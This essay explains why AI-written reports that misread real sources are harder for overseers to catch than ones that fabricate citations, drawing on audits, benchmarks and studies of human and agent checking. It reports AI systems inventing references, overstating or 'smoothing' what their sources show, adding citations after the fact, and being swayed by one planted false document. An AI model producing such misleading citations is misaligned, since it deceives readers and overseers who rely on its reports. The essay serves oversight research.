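# Why plausible misreadings of real sources are harder to oversee than outright fabrications

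## What a citation lets an overseer check, and the two ways it fails

A citation names the source for a statement so that a reader who doubts the statement can check the source. AI systems now cite papers and web pages by the hundred. Some of these systems, called deep research agents, search, read and write long cited reports with little human help. *Is Deep Research Reliable?* (Zhu, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes how such an agent works. The agent splits a question into parts, searches repeatedly, collects notes on what it finds and writes the report from those notes.

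An overseer, either a person or a system, then has to decide whether the report is good enough to accept. Overseers often do not know the subject well, and nobody can read two hundred sources in an afternoon. Scalable oversight means supervising AI work that the overseer cannot check directly and in full. Some of its methods are elaborate, such as staging a debate between models, while checking citations is one of the simplest.

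A citation lets an overseer replace a hard question with an easier one. Finding out whether a drug works may take years, but anyone with a copy of the cited paper can check whether it reports that the drug works. OpenAI relied on this when it trained WebGPT, an early model that browsed the web and collected references for its answers. Nakano, Hilton and colleagues (2021), in *WebGPT*, argued that people struggle to grade the accuracy of arbitrary claims, which can be technical, subjective or vague. Judging how well a set of sources supports a claim is easier to do and easier to write down as a procedure, so graders agree more often. DeepMind's GopherCite model went further and printed a supporting passage beside each answer. Menick, Trebacz and colleagues (2022), in *Teaching language models to support answers with verified quotes*, reasoned that human raters could judge a short quotation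 faster than an entire web page.

Fok and Weld (2023) argue more generally, in *In Search of Verifiability*, that an AI system's explanation helps a human decision maker only to the extent that it lets that person verify the answer. One of their examples is a maze. Finding a route takes a long search, but anyone can trace a highlighted route and see whether it runs into a wall. A citation at its best is like the highlighted route. A pointer to a 300-page document with no page number is much less useful but looks just as credible. Nakano and colleagues worried that citations make answers seem more authoritative and that people may rely on them without checking them.

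### What a citation promises

A writer who cites a source implies that it exists as described and that it supports the sentence citing it. An existence check tests the first claim, and a support check tests the second. Verma (2026), in *Is this Citation on Point?*, notes that lawyers who cite a case represent that it supports their claim, and that professional rules require them to verify this before filing.

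Most checks count claim-citation pairs, each made up of one sentence of a report and one source it cites, so a sentence with three citations makes three pairs. In *Cited but Not Verified*, Onweller, Lumer and colleagues (2026) wrote a program that splits reports into these pairs. When a passage has only one citation, at the end, the program pairs it with every uncited sentence before it. For each pair, they then check whether the link opens, whether the page is on the right topic, and whether the page supports the stated facts. They call this order an "increasing hierarchy of verification difficulty".

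Rashkin, Nikolaev and colleagues (2021), in *Measuring Attribution in Natural Language Generation Models*, give a usable test for whether a cited passage supports a sentence. The passage *P* supports the sentence *s* if an ordinary reader would agree with "According to *P*, *s*". Their example is a sentence saying that George Harrison was 25 when his first solo album came out. The passage gives his birth date and the album's release date, but not his age. The sentence passes because the reader can do the subtraction, so even a good citation may require some inference.

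A citation is unsupported if it fails a support check for any reason, including a dead link or an off-topic page. One kind of unsupported citation is a misreading, in which a real source is cited, whether by accident or on purpose, for a claim that is absent from it or goes beyond its evidence.

Much of the literature uses "hallucination" for both fabricated sources and misreadings of real ones, which hides the difference between them. LexisNexis, a legal publisher, advertised "linked hallucination-free legal citations" from its AI tool. According to *Hallucination-Free?* (2024), a study of such tools, this is true only in the narrow sense that the links lead to real documents. Those documents can still be irrelevant or contradict the answer.

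### An invented trial and seven kinds of failure

In an invented example, a hospital tests a sleep tablet on 120 adults for eight weeks. People who take the tablet sleep longer, on average, than people who take a dummy pill, but the tablet has no effect in participants over 65, and the published paper reports this. An AI later writes a report on insomnia that contains two unsupported claims. The first, "The tablet prevents relapse for a year", cites a paper that does not exist. The second, "The tablet works in adults of all ages", cites the real trial.

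The table uses the same trial to illustrate each way a citation can go wrong. It lists the errors roughly in order of how much work it takes to expose them, from least to most.

| Failure | In the invented trial | Work that exposes it |
|---|---|---|
| Fabricated source | The relapse sentence and its nonexistent paper | Search an index |
| Wrong details of a real source | The real trial with the wrong year or first author | Compare the citation with the record |
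| Fabricated quotation | Words in quotation marks that the trial paper does not contain | Get the full text and search it |
| True quotation out of context | "Participants slept longer", lifted from a sentence about the under-65s only | Read the surrounding passage |
| Wrong finding | "The tablet shortened sleep" | Find the result and compare |
| Lost qualifier or widened scope | "Works in adults of all ages" | Read the results and limits, then judge the wording |
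| One-sided conclusion from many sources | "Research shows the tablet works", when other trials the report cites found nothing | Read all the sources and weigh them |

A fabricated source is either a cited work that does not exist or a false record assembled from parts of real ones. *Testing Our Foundations* (2026) identified 30 hallucinated references in the computing education literature. Of these, 13 matched no publication, and 17 joined a real title to false authors, venues or years. *Do Deployment Constraints Make LLMs Hallucinate Citations?* (2026) describes false records whose details each look right on their own: respectable venues attached to titles they never published, surnames from the right discipline shuffled into new author lists, and titles that nearly paraphrase real ones.

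The line between a fabricated citation and one with wrong details is therefore unclear. *Do AI chatbots find what experts would?* (2026), a study of medical questions, treats a wrong lead author or journal as a metadata error if the reference still leads to a real publication. It found such errors in 3.0% of 7,676 matched citations, plus 23 citations that did not lead to any publication. A real title with the wrong authors could count as a metadata error in one study and a hallucination in the other, so published fabrication rates do not always measure the same thing.

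A fabricated quotation credits a real source with words it does not contain. Verma reproduces one from a court filing. The case, *Zubulake v. UBS Warburg*, exists and the citation to it is accurate, but the quoted sentence about a lawyer's duty to supervise is nowhere in the opinion. The quotation is easy to believe because it fits the principles discussed in the *Zubulake* rulings. The University of Sydney's *When a real reference isn’t real evidence* describes an engineering teacher who found the same problem in student work. Nonexistent papers were often quick to spot. When the paper was real but the quotation was not, the marker had to open the source, search for the words, check whether the claim appeared elsewhere, and sometimes read whole sections because the search failed on a scanned text.

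Software can prevent a model from fabricating quotations. Menick and colleagues constrained GopherCite so that it could quote only exact strings from the documents it had retrieved. The model could still choose genuine passages that gave the wrong impression, even from authoritative sources.

The remaining errors are misreadings, and their order of difficulty is only approximate. Some wrong findings are quick to catch. *Deep FinResearch Bench* (2026) describes an AI-written report that dated the closure of a UK investigation into Amazon to February 2024. A short timetable on the government page it cited lists the closure as 3 November. Other errors take more reading to catch. In *Who Checks the Citations?*, Liu, Stammbach and Henderson (2026) describe a brief that cited *Blackwell v. Eskin* for a rule about what a defamation plaintiff must prove. The case exists but contains no such ruling,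 and a checker has to go through the opinion to establish that.

Lost qualifiers are hard to catch because part of the sentence is true. The tablet does work in some adults, so a reader who opens the trial paper and stops at the headline result will find support for "works in adults of all ages" and move on. The difficulty grows when a conclusion draws on many sources. *Quantifying Claim Smoothing by LLM Research Agents* (Singha Roy, Wadhwa and Durrett, 2026) calls this smoothing, which means stating a conclusion more firmly or broadly than the cited evidence as a whole allows, even though some of that evidence supports it.

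These problems predate AI. Medical researchers have long separated "citation inaccuracy", such as a misspelled author's name, from "quotation inaccuracy", where the claim misrepresents the source, whether or not it uses quotation marks. Baethge and Jergas (2025), in *Systematic review and meta-analysis of quotation inaccuracy in medicine*, pooled 46 studies of references published between 1984 and 2022. They estimate that 16.9% of the quotations that human authors, reviewers and editors let through were wrong in some way and 8.0% were seriously wrong, with no improvement over time.

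### Accurate reports of wrong sources

Suppose the sleep trial was botched and the tablet does nothing for anyone. A report stating that the trial found longer sleep in adults under 65 would mislead readers about the tablet, even though it cited the trial accurately. Rashkin and colleagues deliberately limit their test to what the source says and leave its quality to other methods. Bad sources are still a serious problem. When Zhu and colleagues added one credible-looking false document to the material available to deep research agents, the share of reports endorsing its false conclusion rose from 0% to 54.7% on average, and even a flawless support check would pass the sentences that did so.

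A true claim can also have a fabricated citation. *Deep FinResearch Bench* includes a report that correctly gave the price of Synopsys's takeover of Ansys as $35 billion but cited a web page that never existed. Citation checks test whether a source supports a sentence, so checking whether the sentence is true requires separate evidence.

Researchers use "citation faithfulness" in two senses, which causes similar confusion. In the first, the source supports the claim. Ding, Nannapaneni and De la Cruz Weinstein (2026) use it this way in *Do LLM Attribution Metrics Transfer?*, and so does *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* (2026), which contrasts faithfulness failures with sources that do not exist. In the second, the model used the source to produce the claim. In *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions*, Wallat, Heuss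 and colleagues (2024) give the example of a model that answers from memory that Berlin is the capital of Germany, then finds a document that agrees. The citation is correct, but the model did not use the document to produce the answer. In their experiment, up to 57% of citations were added after the fact in this way.

van Dort and Heuss (2026), in *How Do LLMs Cite?*, looked inside a small Llama model and found that its decision to cite leaned heavily on shortcuts, such as the same name appearing in the question and the document. That matters for understanding models. An overseer holding a finished report cannot see any of it, since a model can print identical text either way. Faithfulness from here on means that the source supports the claim.

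### Looking up and reading

The case for treating misreadings as the harder problem goes in steps.

1. The relapse sentence cites a paper that does not exist. A clerk or a short program can expose it by searching an index, with no knowledge of sleep medicine.
2. "Works in adults of all ages" survives the same search, because the trial is real and the reference is accurate.
3. To expose that sentence, somebody has to open the paper, find the result for people over 65, and judge that "all ages" contradicts it.
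4. Reading and judging take longer than looking up, and the bill grows with the number of citations and the difficulty of the sources.

Aaron Tay, a data services librarian, also says that a database match can show that a paper is real but not that it supports the sentence citing it. Tay adds that dedicated academic search tools almost never invent references because ordinary code can compare each one with the list of papers the tool retrieved.

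Misreadings usually take more effort to check than fabrications, but there are exceptions. Databases have gaps, so a failed lookup does not prove that a source was invented. In the test set that Liu and colleagues built, 132 genuine legal citations returned nothing from CourtListener, a free database of US court opinions, and the Gemini 2.5 Flash model wrongly flagged 65.9% of them. The Amazon date is a misreading, but a minute's reading would expose it.

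To measure how often citation errors escape, researchers test verifiers, models that read a claim and a passage and judge whether the passage supports the claim. They compare the verifier's judgments with gold labels, which are human judgments of support treated as the right answers. The catch rate, which Verma and others call "recall", is the share of unsupported citations that a check flags. A false alarm is a supported citation that the check flags, and Verma and others call the share of supported citations flagged the "false positive rate". Both rates matter because a verifier that flags every citation has a perfect catch rate but is useless.

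If a report contains *N* errors of some kind, a check reaches a share *r* of them, and the check has catch rate *c*, then the number that escape is

*N* × (1 − *r* × *c*).

Suppose an overseer looks up every citation, which catches 95% of fabricated sources. Because reading takes longer, the overseer reads the source behind only one citation in ten, and catches 80% of the misreadings among those. Out of 100 fabricated sources, 5 go undetected, compared with 92 out of 100 misreadings. Perfect reading would only reduce the 92 to 90, because the overseer never reads the sources behind the other 90. If the overseer does neither check, every fabrication and every misreading goes undetected, and the difference disappears. This is a real possibility, as Liu and colleagues identified more than 1,000 court filings with fabricated citations that nobody caught before filing.

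Misreadings should therefore escape detection more often than fabrications only where overseers actually check that cited sources exist and limit how often they check whether those sources support the claims. This is hard to test because studies tend to count the errors that are easy to count. When Liu and colleagues measured how often eight versions of ChatGPT produced bad legal citations, they counted missing cases and mismatched names, but not real cases cited for propositions they do not support.

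## Checking that the source exists and contains the quoted words

The easiest checks on a citation compare one string of characters with another. An overseer would first follow the citation's identifier or web address, then compare the citation's details with a registry. If the system that wrote the report kept a list of what it retrieved, the overseer can check that the cited work is on it. If the report quotes the work, the last step is to search the work's text for the quoted words.

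### Following the link and comparing the details

Many papers have a DOI, a permanent identifier that leads to the paper's page. Papers in PubMed, the US index of biomedical research, also have a PubMed ID. An identifier that leads nowhere is a warning sign, but one that works proves little by itself, because a model can attach a real identifier to an invented title.

*CITECHECK* (Khajavi, Sadeghi and colleagues, 2026) describes a program that checks whether a cited paper exists and whether its details are correct. The program searches Crossref, a registry of publishers' records, and two large research indexes, Semantic Scholar and OpenAlex, for the real publication closest to the citation. A language model then scores how well the citation's title, authors, year and identifier match the record. The team built a benchmark of 982 physics citations, leaving some intact and corrupting the rest.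 On the held-out portion, the program sorted 88.9% correctly into accurate citations, real papers with wrong details, and papers that do not exist. It does not test whether a paper supports the claim it is cited for.

Comparisons against a registry have to allow for small errors, because references to real papers are often slightly wrong. In *BibTeX Citation Hallucinations in Scientific Publishing Agents*, Rao and Callison-Burch (2026) gave three models with web search the title and first author of 931 papers and asked for the complete reference. The models got every field right in 50.9% of entries, and in 78.3% after revising their entries against authoritative records.

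A program can use a different test for web addresses. It requests the page and, if the server replies that the page doesn't exist, looks for an old copy in the Wayback Machine, a public archive of the web. If there is a copy, the address was probably real once. Otherwise, it was probably invented. *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* introduces an 83-line tool for this test.

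### Matching tags to retrieved records

Some research tools prevent invented references while they write the report. Tay describes a common design:

1. The tool searches an index and gives each record it retrieves a tag, such as R1 or R2.
2. The model writes an answer from those records and cites them only by tag.
3. Ordinary code compares every tag in the draft with the list of retrieved records. If a tag is not on the list, the model has to write the answer again.
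4. Code replaces each valid tag with the authors, title and link stored in the index.

The model never writes a title or an author's name, so it cannot invent one. It might cite R9 when the search returned only five records, but the code in step 3 always catches this. *MuninAI* (2026), which describes a research system that groups can host themselves, gives a related reason for using tags, citing Rao and Callison-Burch's finding that models get the DOI wrong more often than any other field.

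Tay tested this informally on 100 references from Consensus and Undermind, two academic search tools. An automated checker matched 93 of them to real works and flagged the other seven as suspicious. All seven were real papers whose records had errors, such as a missing DOI or the title of an earlier version.

Models that write references themselves do much worse. In *GHOSTCITE*, Xu, Qiu and colleagues (2026) asked 13 models, most released in 2025, for references in 40 areas of computer science. The share of invalid references ranged from 14% to 95%, depending on the model.

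Searching the web helps, but a model that still types out the address itself can get it wrong. *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations* tested ten search-based systems from 2025, whose listed results cover 23,269 addresses. The share of addresses that were dead and had no archived copy ranged from 3.0% to 13.3%. It was 10.7% across the two deep research agents and 4.8% across the eight simpler systems. These dead addresses may arise when a model blends parts of the addresses it has retrieved into a plausible new one. In a further experiment, three models could run the link checker on their own citations and replace the bad ones. Dead addresses fell below 1% of the total, and GPT-5.1's share fell from 16.0% to 0.6%.

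None of this prevents misreadings. Suppose the sleep trial is record R1 and the model tags the sentence "The tablet works in adults of all ages" with R1. The tag is on the list, so the code accepts it and adds a correct reference to a paper that reports no effect in people over 65. Extra validation can catch a model that tags R1 for something it took from R2, as Tay points out, but a model that cites the right paper and overstates the paper's findings is harder to catch.

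### Searching for the quoted words

Checking quotations for fabrication by hand is slow, as the engineering teacher at the University of Sydney found. A script with the full text can check whether it contains the quoted words in a fraction of a second. The script removes line breaks and end-of-line hyphens, makes the quotation marks uniform, and searches for the exact string. If the quotation contains an ellipsis, the script searches for the pieces on either side of it, in order.

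A script that checks quotations needs the source's text. A scanned page may be an image with no searchable text, and a translation or later edition may word the quoted sentence differently, so someone should look at the source when a search fails. *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations* lists invented quotations among the ways citations fail but leaves measuring them to a separate study.

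An accurate quotation can still mislead. The words "Participants slept longer" appear in the trial paper, but in a sentence about people under 65. The script finds the words and passes the quotation. It could also print the surrounding sentences, but someone would have to read them and decide whether the quotation is fair.

The table runs four errors from the invented trial through each check.

| Check | Relapse claim citing a nonexistent paper | Invented quotation from the real trial | "Participants slept longer", out of context | "Works in adults of all ages" |
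|---|---|---|---|---|
| Follow the identifier | Caught, unless the identifier belongs to another paper | Passes | Passes | Passes |
| Compare with a registry | Caught | Passes | Passes | Passes |
| Match to retrieved records | Caught | Passes | Passes | Passes |
| Search for the quoted words | No text to search | Caught | Passes | Nothing to search for |

### Auditing millions of references

Because these checks are mechanical, researchers can run them on a large scale. For *LLM hallucinations in the wild*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) collected 111 million references from 2.5 million papers. The papers came from arXiv, bioRxiv and SSRN, which post research before peer review, and from PubMed Central, an archive of biomedical journal articles. The team searched for each reference's title in Semantic Scholar and OpenAlex. They used a language model to set aside non-academic sources and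 repair garbled titles, then searched Google Scholar for whatever was left.

Some real references also fail a search like this. Zhao and colleagues therefore measured the share that failed before chatbots were in wide use, treated it as the normal error rate, and counted only the excess. The excess rose most steeply from mid-2024. By August 2025, it had reached 0.39% of references on arXiv, 0.21% on bioRxiv, 0.27% in PubMed Central and 1.91% on SSRN. They estimate that the four collections gained 146,932 invented references in 2025. The method gives a total but doesn't identify which references are invented.

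Maxim Topaz of Columbia University and colleagues looked for individual fabricated references instead, in an audit that *The Lancet* published in May 2026. According to HealthDay (2026), they checked the 97.1 million references with a PubMed ID in about 2.5 million PubMed Central papers, leaving out the 23% of references without one. *Detecting Hallucinated and Suspicious Citations* (Badalova and Mayr, 2026) reports that the audit found 4,046 fabricated references in 2,810 papers. The share of papers with a fabricated reference rose from one in 2,828 in 2023 to one in 277 in early 2026.

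The two audits give very different rates for the same archive. Tay quotes the Lancet figure for late 2025 as 51.3 fabricated references per 10,000 papers. At an average of about 39 checked references per paper, that is roughly 0.013% of references, about a twentieth of the 0.27% that Zhao and colleagues estimate. Much of the gap is probably because the Lancet team left out references without a PubMed ID. A paper that does not exist has no PubMed ID of its own, so many fabricated references would have been left out.

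Xu and colleagues used a title-matching program to check 2.2 million citations from 56,381 papers at eight leading conferences on AI and computer security. The program flagged 2,530 citations whose closest match fell below a similarity score of 0.9, a difference of a word or two in a long title. Sixteen research assistants spent about a month reviewing them by hand and found that 1,301 were real papers, 490 were websites or other non-academic sources, and 739 were invalid. Of the invalid citations, 603 were untraceable and 136 had wrong details. The share of papers with an invalid citation averaged 0.89% from 2020 to 2024 and rose to 1.61% in 2025.

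These counts are probably too low. To look for missed errors, Xu and colleagues reviewed 400 citations that their program had accepted and found nothing wrong. But even with that result, up to about 0.75% of the accepted citations could be wrong, which would be more than 16,000 citations. The Lancet audit has a similar gap. Practical Neurology notes that the audit's validation estimated how many of the flagged references were truly fabricated, but not how many fabrications the audit missed.

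Checking support at this scale is much harder. *OpenBioRQ* (2026), a benchmark of unsolved biomedical questions, examined 4,649 citations produced by three models, all to existing works. A judging model classified 37.4% of the cited works as fully supporting the claim, 46.7% as partly supporting it and 15.9% as not supporting it. With a second judging model, the last figure was 10.6%. The audit by Zhao and colleagues covered more than 20,000 times as many references. They describe real citations that do not support the claim as more common than invented ones and harder to detect, but their study did not measure them.

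### Where these checks go wrong

Finding a source in an index proves that it exists only if the index contains only real works. Google Scholar can list works that don't exist, because when it cannot match a reference to a document, it sometimes creates a bare entry for the missing work, marked as a citation. In *Why Ghost References Still Haunt Us in 2025*, Tay traces a nonexistent paper that had collected 43 citations in this way. Some of the citing papers were dated 2019 and 2021, before ChatGPT, so people may have started the error by copying or misremembering a reference. When Tay asked the free version of ChatGPT to find the paper, it replied that the paper existed and pointed to a journal page that had cited it.

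Zhao and colleagues found a growing number of these entries, which could also mislead their own audit. They accepted a reference as valid if Google Scholar showed several papers citing the same title, so a fabricated reference that enough people had copied would pass. According to Tay, OpenAlex and Semantic Scholar do not appear to create such entries, which makes them safer to check against.

People can also create the missing source. *The Case of the Mysterious Citations* (Bienz, Pearson and Garcia de Gonzalo, 2026) describes a reference in a conference paper for which nothing was found at the cited location. The cited title appeared on ResearchGate, a site where anyone can upload a manuscript. The upload had empty figures and was dated the day of the citing paper's submission deadline.

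Missing identifiers are common too. Bienz and colleagues compared the 2021 and 2025 proceedings of four supercomputing conferences and found that the vast majority of references had no DOI or arXiv number. They had to match titles instead, accepting only perfect matches, and then check five to ten references per paper by hand. Many of these were real papers that had been cited from an earlier preprint with a different title. That left 38 references, in 13 of 353 papers, whose titles did not exist as cited. All 38 were in the 2025 proceedings, and some were rewordings of real titles.

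Automated tools can raise far more false alarms than this. Badalova and Mayr tested five reference checkers on 104 references from three documents, 71 of them sound and 33 faulty. Each tool wrongly flagged 20 to 53 of the sound references and missed 1 to 15 of the faulty ones. RefChecker caught the most faulty references, 32 of the 33, but it also flagged 36 of the 71 sound ones. At those rates, if 0.39% of references were invented, as on arXiv, RefChecker would flag about 38 references correctly and 5,000 wrongly in a batch of 10,000. The test was small, and some of the errors came from software that misread the PDF files. The much larger GHOSTCITE audit wrongly flagged fewer than one citation in 1,000, so careful design can greatly reduce false alarms.

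About 10.1% of the web links from OpenAI's deep research agent did not open, but nearly two-thirds of those had archived copies, so they had once led to real pages. An overseer who treated every dead link as an invention would be wrong about most of them. The archive is incomplete, so some real pages that it never saved will still look invented.

Publishers' websites often block automated visitors. In a second set of tests, *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations* found that between 6.6% and 17.0% of web addresses returned a "forbidden" message, depending on the model. Almost all of these addresses opened in an ordinary browser. A paywall is only a minor obstacle to checking that a source exists, because registries list the title and authors for free, but it can prevent a search for quoted words altogether.

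### Why inventions still reach print

Many authors and reviewers skip even these easy checks. Xu and colleagues surveyed researchers and found that 41.5% of the 94 who gave valid answers copy reference entries without checking them. Of the 30 who answered as reviewers, 76.7% do not thoroughly check references, and 80.0% have never suspected a fake reference in a submission. People tend to overstate their diligence in surveys, so the true figures may be worse.

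Zhao and colleagues estimate that 78.8% of the nonexistent references submitted to arXiv get past its moderators, who do not systematically audit reference lists. Journals catch a smaller share. The team followed 2,241 bioRxiv preprints with unmatched references to publication and found that 85.3% of the invented references remained in the published versions. Corrections afterwards are rare. Topaz told ThePrint that 98.4% of the papers his team flagged remain uncorrected.

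In 2026, arXiv announced a penalty for authors who do not check what a model has written for them. 404 Media quotes Thomas Dietterich, who chairs arXiv's computer science section, saying that "incontrovertible evidence" of unchecked output brings a one-year ban. His examples of such evidence include hallucinated references and stray remarks from the model, such as an offer to make further changes. After the ban, a reputable peer-reviewed venue must accept the author's papers before arXiv will take them. According to CERN Courier (2026), arXiv uses a detection algorithm to find suspect papers, and readers can file complaints about any it misses.

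The standard of proof is much easier to meet for invented references than for misreadings. A moderator can show that a paper does not exist by searching for it, but an author accused of overstating a real paper can argue about what it means. Even for inventions, Times Higher Education's *Ban for authors submitting AI content ‘welcome but unenforceable’* reports doubts that arXiv can enforce the rule at scale. Submissions have doubled in two years, and Gault (2026) reported in October that arXiv had begun to limit them because its moderators could not keep up.

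## Having people read the source: what it costs and how well they do

Checking that the trial paper exists won't reveal that "The tablet works in adults of all ages" misreads it, so somebody has to read the paper. Researchers also rely on human readers for gold labels, so it matters how often people read cited sources and how accurately they read them.

### What the reader has to do

A support check on one claim-citation pair has four steps.

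1. Find the passage. The reader gets the full text and looks for the part that the sentence relies on. Citations to papers often give no page number, and a keyword search can fail because the source words the point differently.
2. Read around it. The abstract of the trial paper reports longer sleep, but the result for people over 65 may appear only in a table several pages later.
3. Compare scope and strength. The reader checks whom the researchers studied, how large the effect was, and whether they showed a cause or only an association.
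4. Decide whether the match is close enough to count as support.

Readers checking a source can easily stop too early. *DeepFact* (Huang, Ribeiro and colleagues, 2026) describes an AI-written report on language learning. According to the report, a study found that hope and enjoyment went with higher engagement, with a correlation of 0.798, while anxiety reduced participation. Anyone who searched the study for 0.798 would find that correlation, but the study treated "achievement emotions" as a single measure, without separating pleasant emotions from unpleasant ones.

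The fourth step needs a rule, and the choice of rule can change the result. Huang and colleagues count a sentence as supported only if sources cover every factual element in it and no equally credible source contradicts any part. One of their experts rejected a sentence about a research agent because it listed Natural Questions, a dataset of mostly single-step questions, among datasets that require several steps of reasoning. The rest of the sentence was correct, and a more lenient reader would have passed it. In the OpenBioRQ audit, the failure rate rises from about 16% to about 63% when partial support is counted as a failure.

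### How often anyone opens the source

People rarely open the sources cited in an AI-written answer. In *Investigating Click Behaviors On Google Search Result Pages*, Chapekis, Lieb and colleagues (2026) tracked the web browsing of 900 US adults during March 2025. About 18% of their Google searches produced an AI Overview, an AI-written summary above the ordinary results. They clicked on a source cited in the summary in about 1% of visits to those pages.

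The true figure may be somewhat higher, because Chapekis and colleagues counted only the first three sources in each summary. They also collected the summaries in April, so some may have cited different sources when people first saw them. Many searches are also casual, and someone looking up a film's running time has much less reason to check the sources than an overseer judging a report.

People seldom check references, even when they have a reason to. In *Analyzing the Presentation, Content, and Utilization of References* (Ouyang and Narechania, 2026), 12 undergraduates judged the accuracy of answers from nine AI systems. They engaged most with ChatGPT's references, but even there the click rate was only about 12%. They often agreed with an answer without looking at its references, and their satisfaction mostly averaged above 4 out of 5. The sample is too small for the exact rates to mean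 much, but the pattern matches the browsing data.

Peer reviewers are closer to the overseer's position, since they judge whether work is good enough to accept. Fang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Inline Citation Verification in Scholarly Communication*, interviewed 12 reviewers in AI and human-computer interaction and surveyed 203 more. The interviewees treated citation checking as a low priority and checked only selected citations. Fang and colleagues also examined the 2026 reviewing guidelines of six leading conferences. None explained how to assess whether a citation supports its claim, and only one encouraged reviewers to look up cited work. Reviewers also have more citations to check than they used to. Papers at CHI, the largest of these conferences on human-computer interaction, averaged about 15 citations in the 1980s and more than 80 in 2024.

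Authors sometimes skip the reading too. In the survey by Xu and colleagues, 13 of 75 authors said they cite AI-suggested papers without reading them.

Length is only part of the explanation. In 1980, a short letter reported that addiction was rare among hospital patients who received narcotics and had no history of addiction. Authors have since cited it more than 1,700 times, often as evidence that opioids are not addictive. According to Fang and colleagues, a 2017 analysis found that fewer than 20% of the citations mentioned that the finding was limited to hospital settings. Anyone could have read the letter in a few minutes and noticed that this limit had been left out.

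### Whether unread citations raise trust

Unopened sources do more harm if citing them makes people trust an answer more. Li and Aral (2025), in *Human Trust in AI Search*, tested whether references raise trust in a study of 4,927 US adults. Participants read AI-generated answers to nine search questions, on subjects such as gun control and vaccines, and rated their trust in each answer on a seven-point scale. One randomly chosen group saw the answers with clickable references, and another saw the same text without them. The references raised trust by 0.091 points, a small effect that chance is unlikely to explain.

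Li and Aral also replaced one link with a broken one in five answers, and one with a working link to an irrelevant page in two. Trust hardly changed, and they found no sign that participants had noticed the bad links. This result is less certain for irrelevant links than for broken ones, because the estimate for irrelevant links is too imprecise to rule out a drop in trust of more than 0.091 points, which would cancel the whole benefit of having references.

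Participants who saw references spent an average of about six seconds longer on each page, which is enough time to glance at a link but far too little to read an article and compare it with the answer.

The experiment did not measure whether people notice misreadings, although its materials contained one. According to Google's answer about adult vaccines, a tetanus booster every ten years is recommended for ages 19 to 26, but the article it cited recommended the booster for a much wider age range. Li and Aral left the vaccine question out of their comparison of good and bad references because they had no accurate version to set against it.

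Ding, Facciani and colleagues (2025), in *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Answers*, found a similar rise in trust but more sensitivity to bad citations. Their 303 participants asked a chatbot their own questions and saw answers with zero, one or five citations. Some received relevant citations, while others received links taken at random from earlier participants' questions. Participants trusted answers with citations more, but five citations raised trust no more than one did. They trusted answers with random citations less than answers with relevant ones, so some people probably noticed that the links had nothing to do with their question.

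In Ding and colleagues' study, participants checked citations for only 193 of 1,976 cited answers (9.8%), where checking meant holding the mouse over a citation number to see the web address. This can expose a link to an unrelated site but not a misreading, because a misread source still has the correct address. The study also found lower trust in the answers that people checked, but could not determine whether checking lowered trust or doubtful people checked more.

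### How well experts do when they try

Huang and colleagues measured how accurately people check reports when they have time, expertise and a financial reason to be careful. They recruited PhD students in five fields, including control theory, education and public health, who had each published at least one peer-reviewed paper as first author in their area. Each student wrote six research questions, had AI systems produce reports on them, and chose the three reports they felt most confident checking. The test set contains 15 reports, which implies five students. The students earned about $30 an hour on average and knew that full payment depended on passing hidden tests.

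A single report can contain hundreds of claims, so the researchers sampled about 40 from each, favoring those that were central to the report's argument or that an automatic checker doubted. As hidden tests, they mixed in 143 claims with known answers, bringing the test set to 621 claims.

Of the 143, 120 were false. The researchers made them by taking genuine sentences from the reports and inserting errors like those they had seen in other AI-written reports. This let them test experts in fields they did not know well themselves, because they only had to confirm that each change had introduced an error. Three of their examples are:

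- swapping two papers, so that each one got credit for the other's finding on antibiotic resistance in soil;
- changing "about one per 1,000 bacterial cells" to one in every 300;
- turning persistence from one of several factors linked to better listening scores into the "primary factor".

The other 23 were true. They were narrow claims, such as a single statistic, with explicit citations, and both a model and a person had confirmed that the source supported them. About a month after the main work, the experts learned how the researchers had made the hidden claims and agreed with 99.3% of the answers.

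Working alone, the experts judged 60.8% of the hidden claims correctly, although they reported high confidence.

The work was also slow. In a pilot, Huang and colleagues found that a hard claim could take hours to check because the evidence was scattered across several technical papers. Checkers were slower and less accurate when a claim fell even slightly outside their specialism. An expert in training language models by trial and error, for example, struggled with a report on models that search for documents. Checkers' attention faded over long sessions, and a second checker from a neighboring specialism often deferred to the first. The whole benchmark of 944 claims, 323 of them checked by the researchers' own team, took more than 400 expert-hours, or about 25 minutes per claim including all the later rounds of review.

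### Experts reviewing an agent's reasons

The same experts did much better when they could examine an AI agent's work. In three further rounds, an agent gave a verdict on each claim, with reasons. Where it disagreed with the current label, the expert compared the two sets of reasons and decided whether to change the label. The experts did not know how good each agent was, and the researchers warned them that both the agents' answers and their own earlier ones contained mistakes.

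The first agent was SmolAgents, a general-purpose system running on OpenAI's GPT-4.1. The next two were versions of DeepFact-Eval, the researchers' own checking agent. It reads the report for context, searches for relevant documents, summarizes them, and asks follow-up questions about details missing from the summaries. It can then search again before giving a verdict.

| Round | What the experts reviewed | Hidden claims judged correctly | Claims needing expert work | Share of expert time |
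|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Claims, with no help | 60.8% (87 of 143) | 621 | 65.5% |
| 1 | SmolAgents with GPT-4.1 | 80.4% (115) | 361 | 21.1% |
| 2 | DeepFact-Eval with GPT-4.1 | 85.3% (122) | 247 | 7.7% |
| 3 | DeepFact-Eval with GPT-5 | 90.9% (130) | 182 | 5.7% |

Huang and colleagues also break down how experts responded to an agent, and the totals match the first review round. The agent was right on 40 claims that the expert had got wrong, and the expert accepted the correction on 32 of them. It was wrong on 23 that the expert had got right, and the expert kept the right answer on 19. This left the experts with 115 correct answers, compared with 87 on their own and 104 for the agent. On the 16 claims that both had got wrong, no expert reached the right answer.

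The GPT-4.1 version of DeepFact-Eval cost about $1.16 a claim and agreed with 83.4% of the benchmark's final labels. Checking related claims in groups of ten lowered the cost to $0.21 a claim and agreement to 76.3%. At $30 an hour, 25 minutes of an expert's time costs about $12.50.

### What the percentages can support

Because 120 of the 143 hidden claims were false, the 60.8% score depends mainly on how many false claims the experts caught. Answering "unsupported" every time would have scored 83.9%, higher than the unaided experts and the first review round. It would still have been a poor way to do the job, because the experts couldn't have known what share of the hidden claims were false, and most of the ordinary claims around them were sound.

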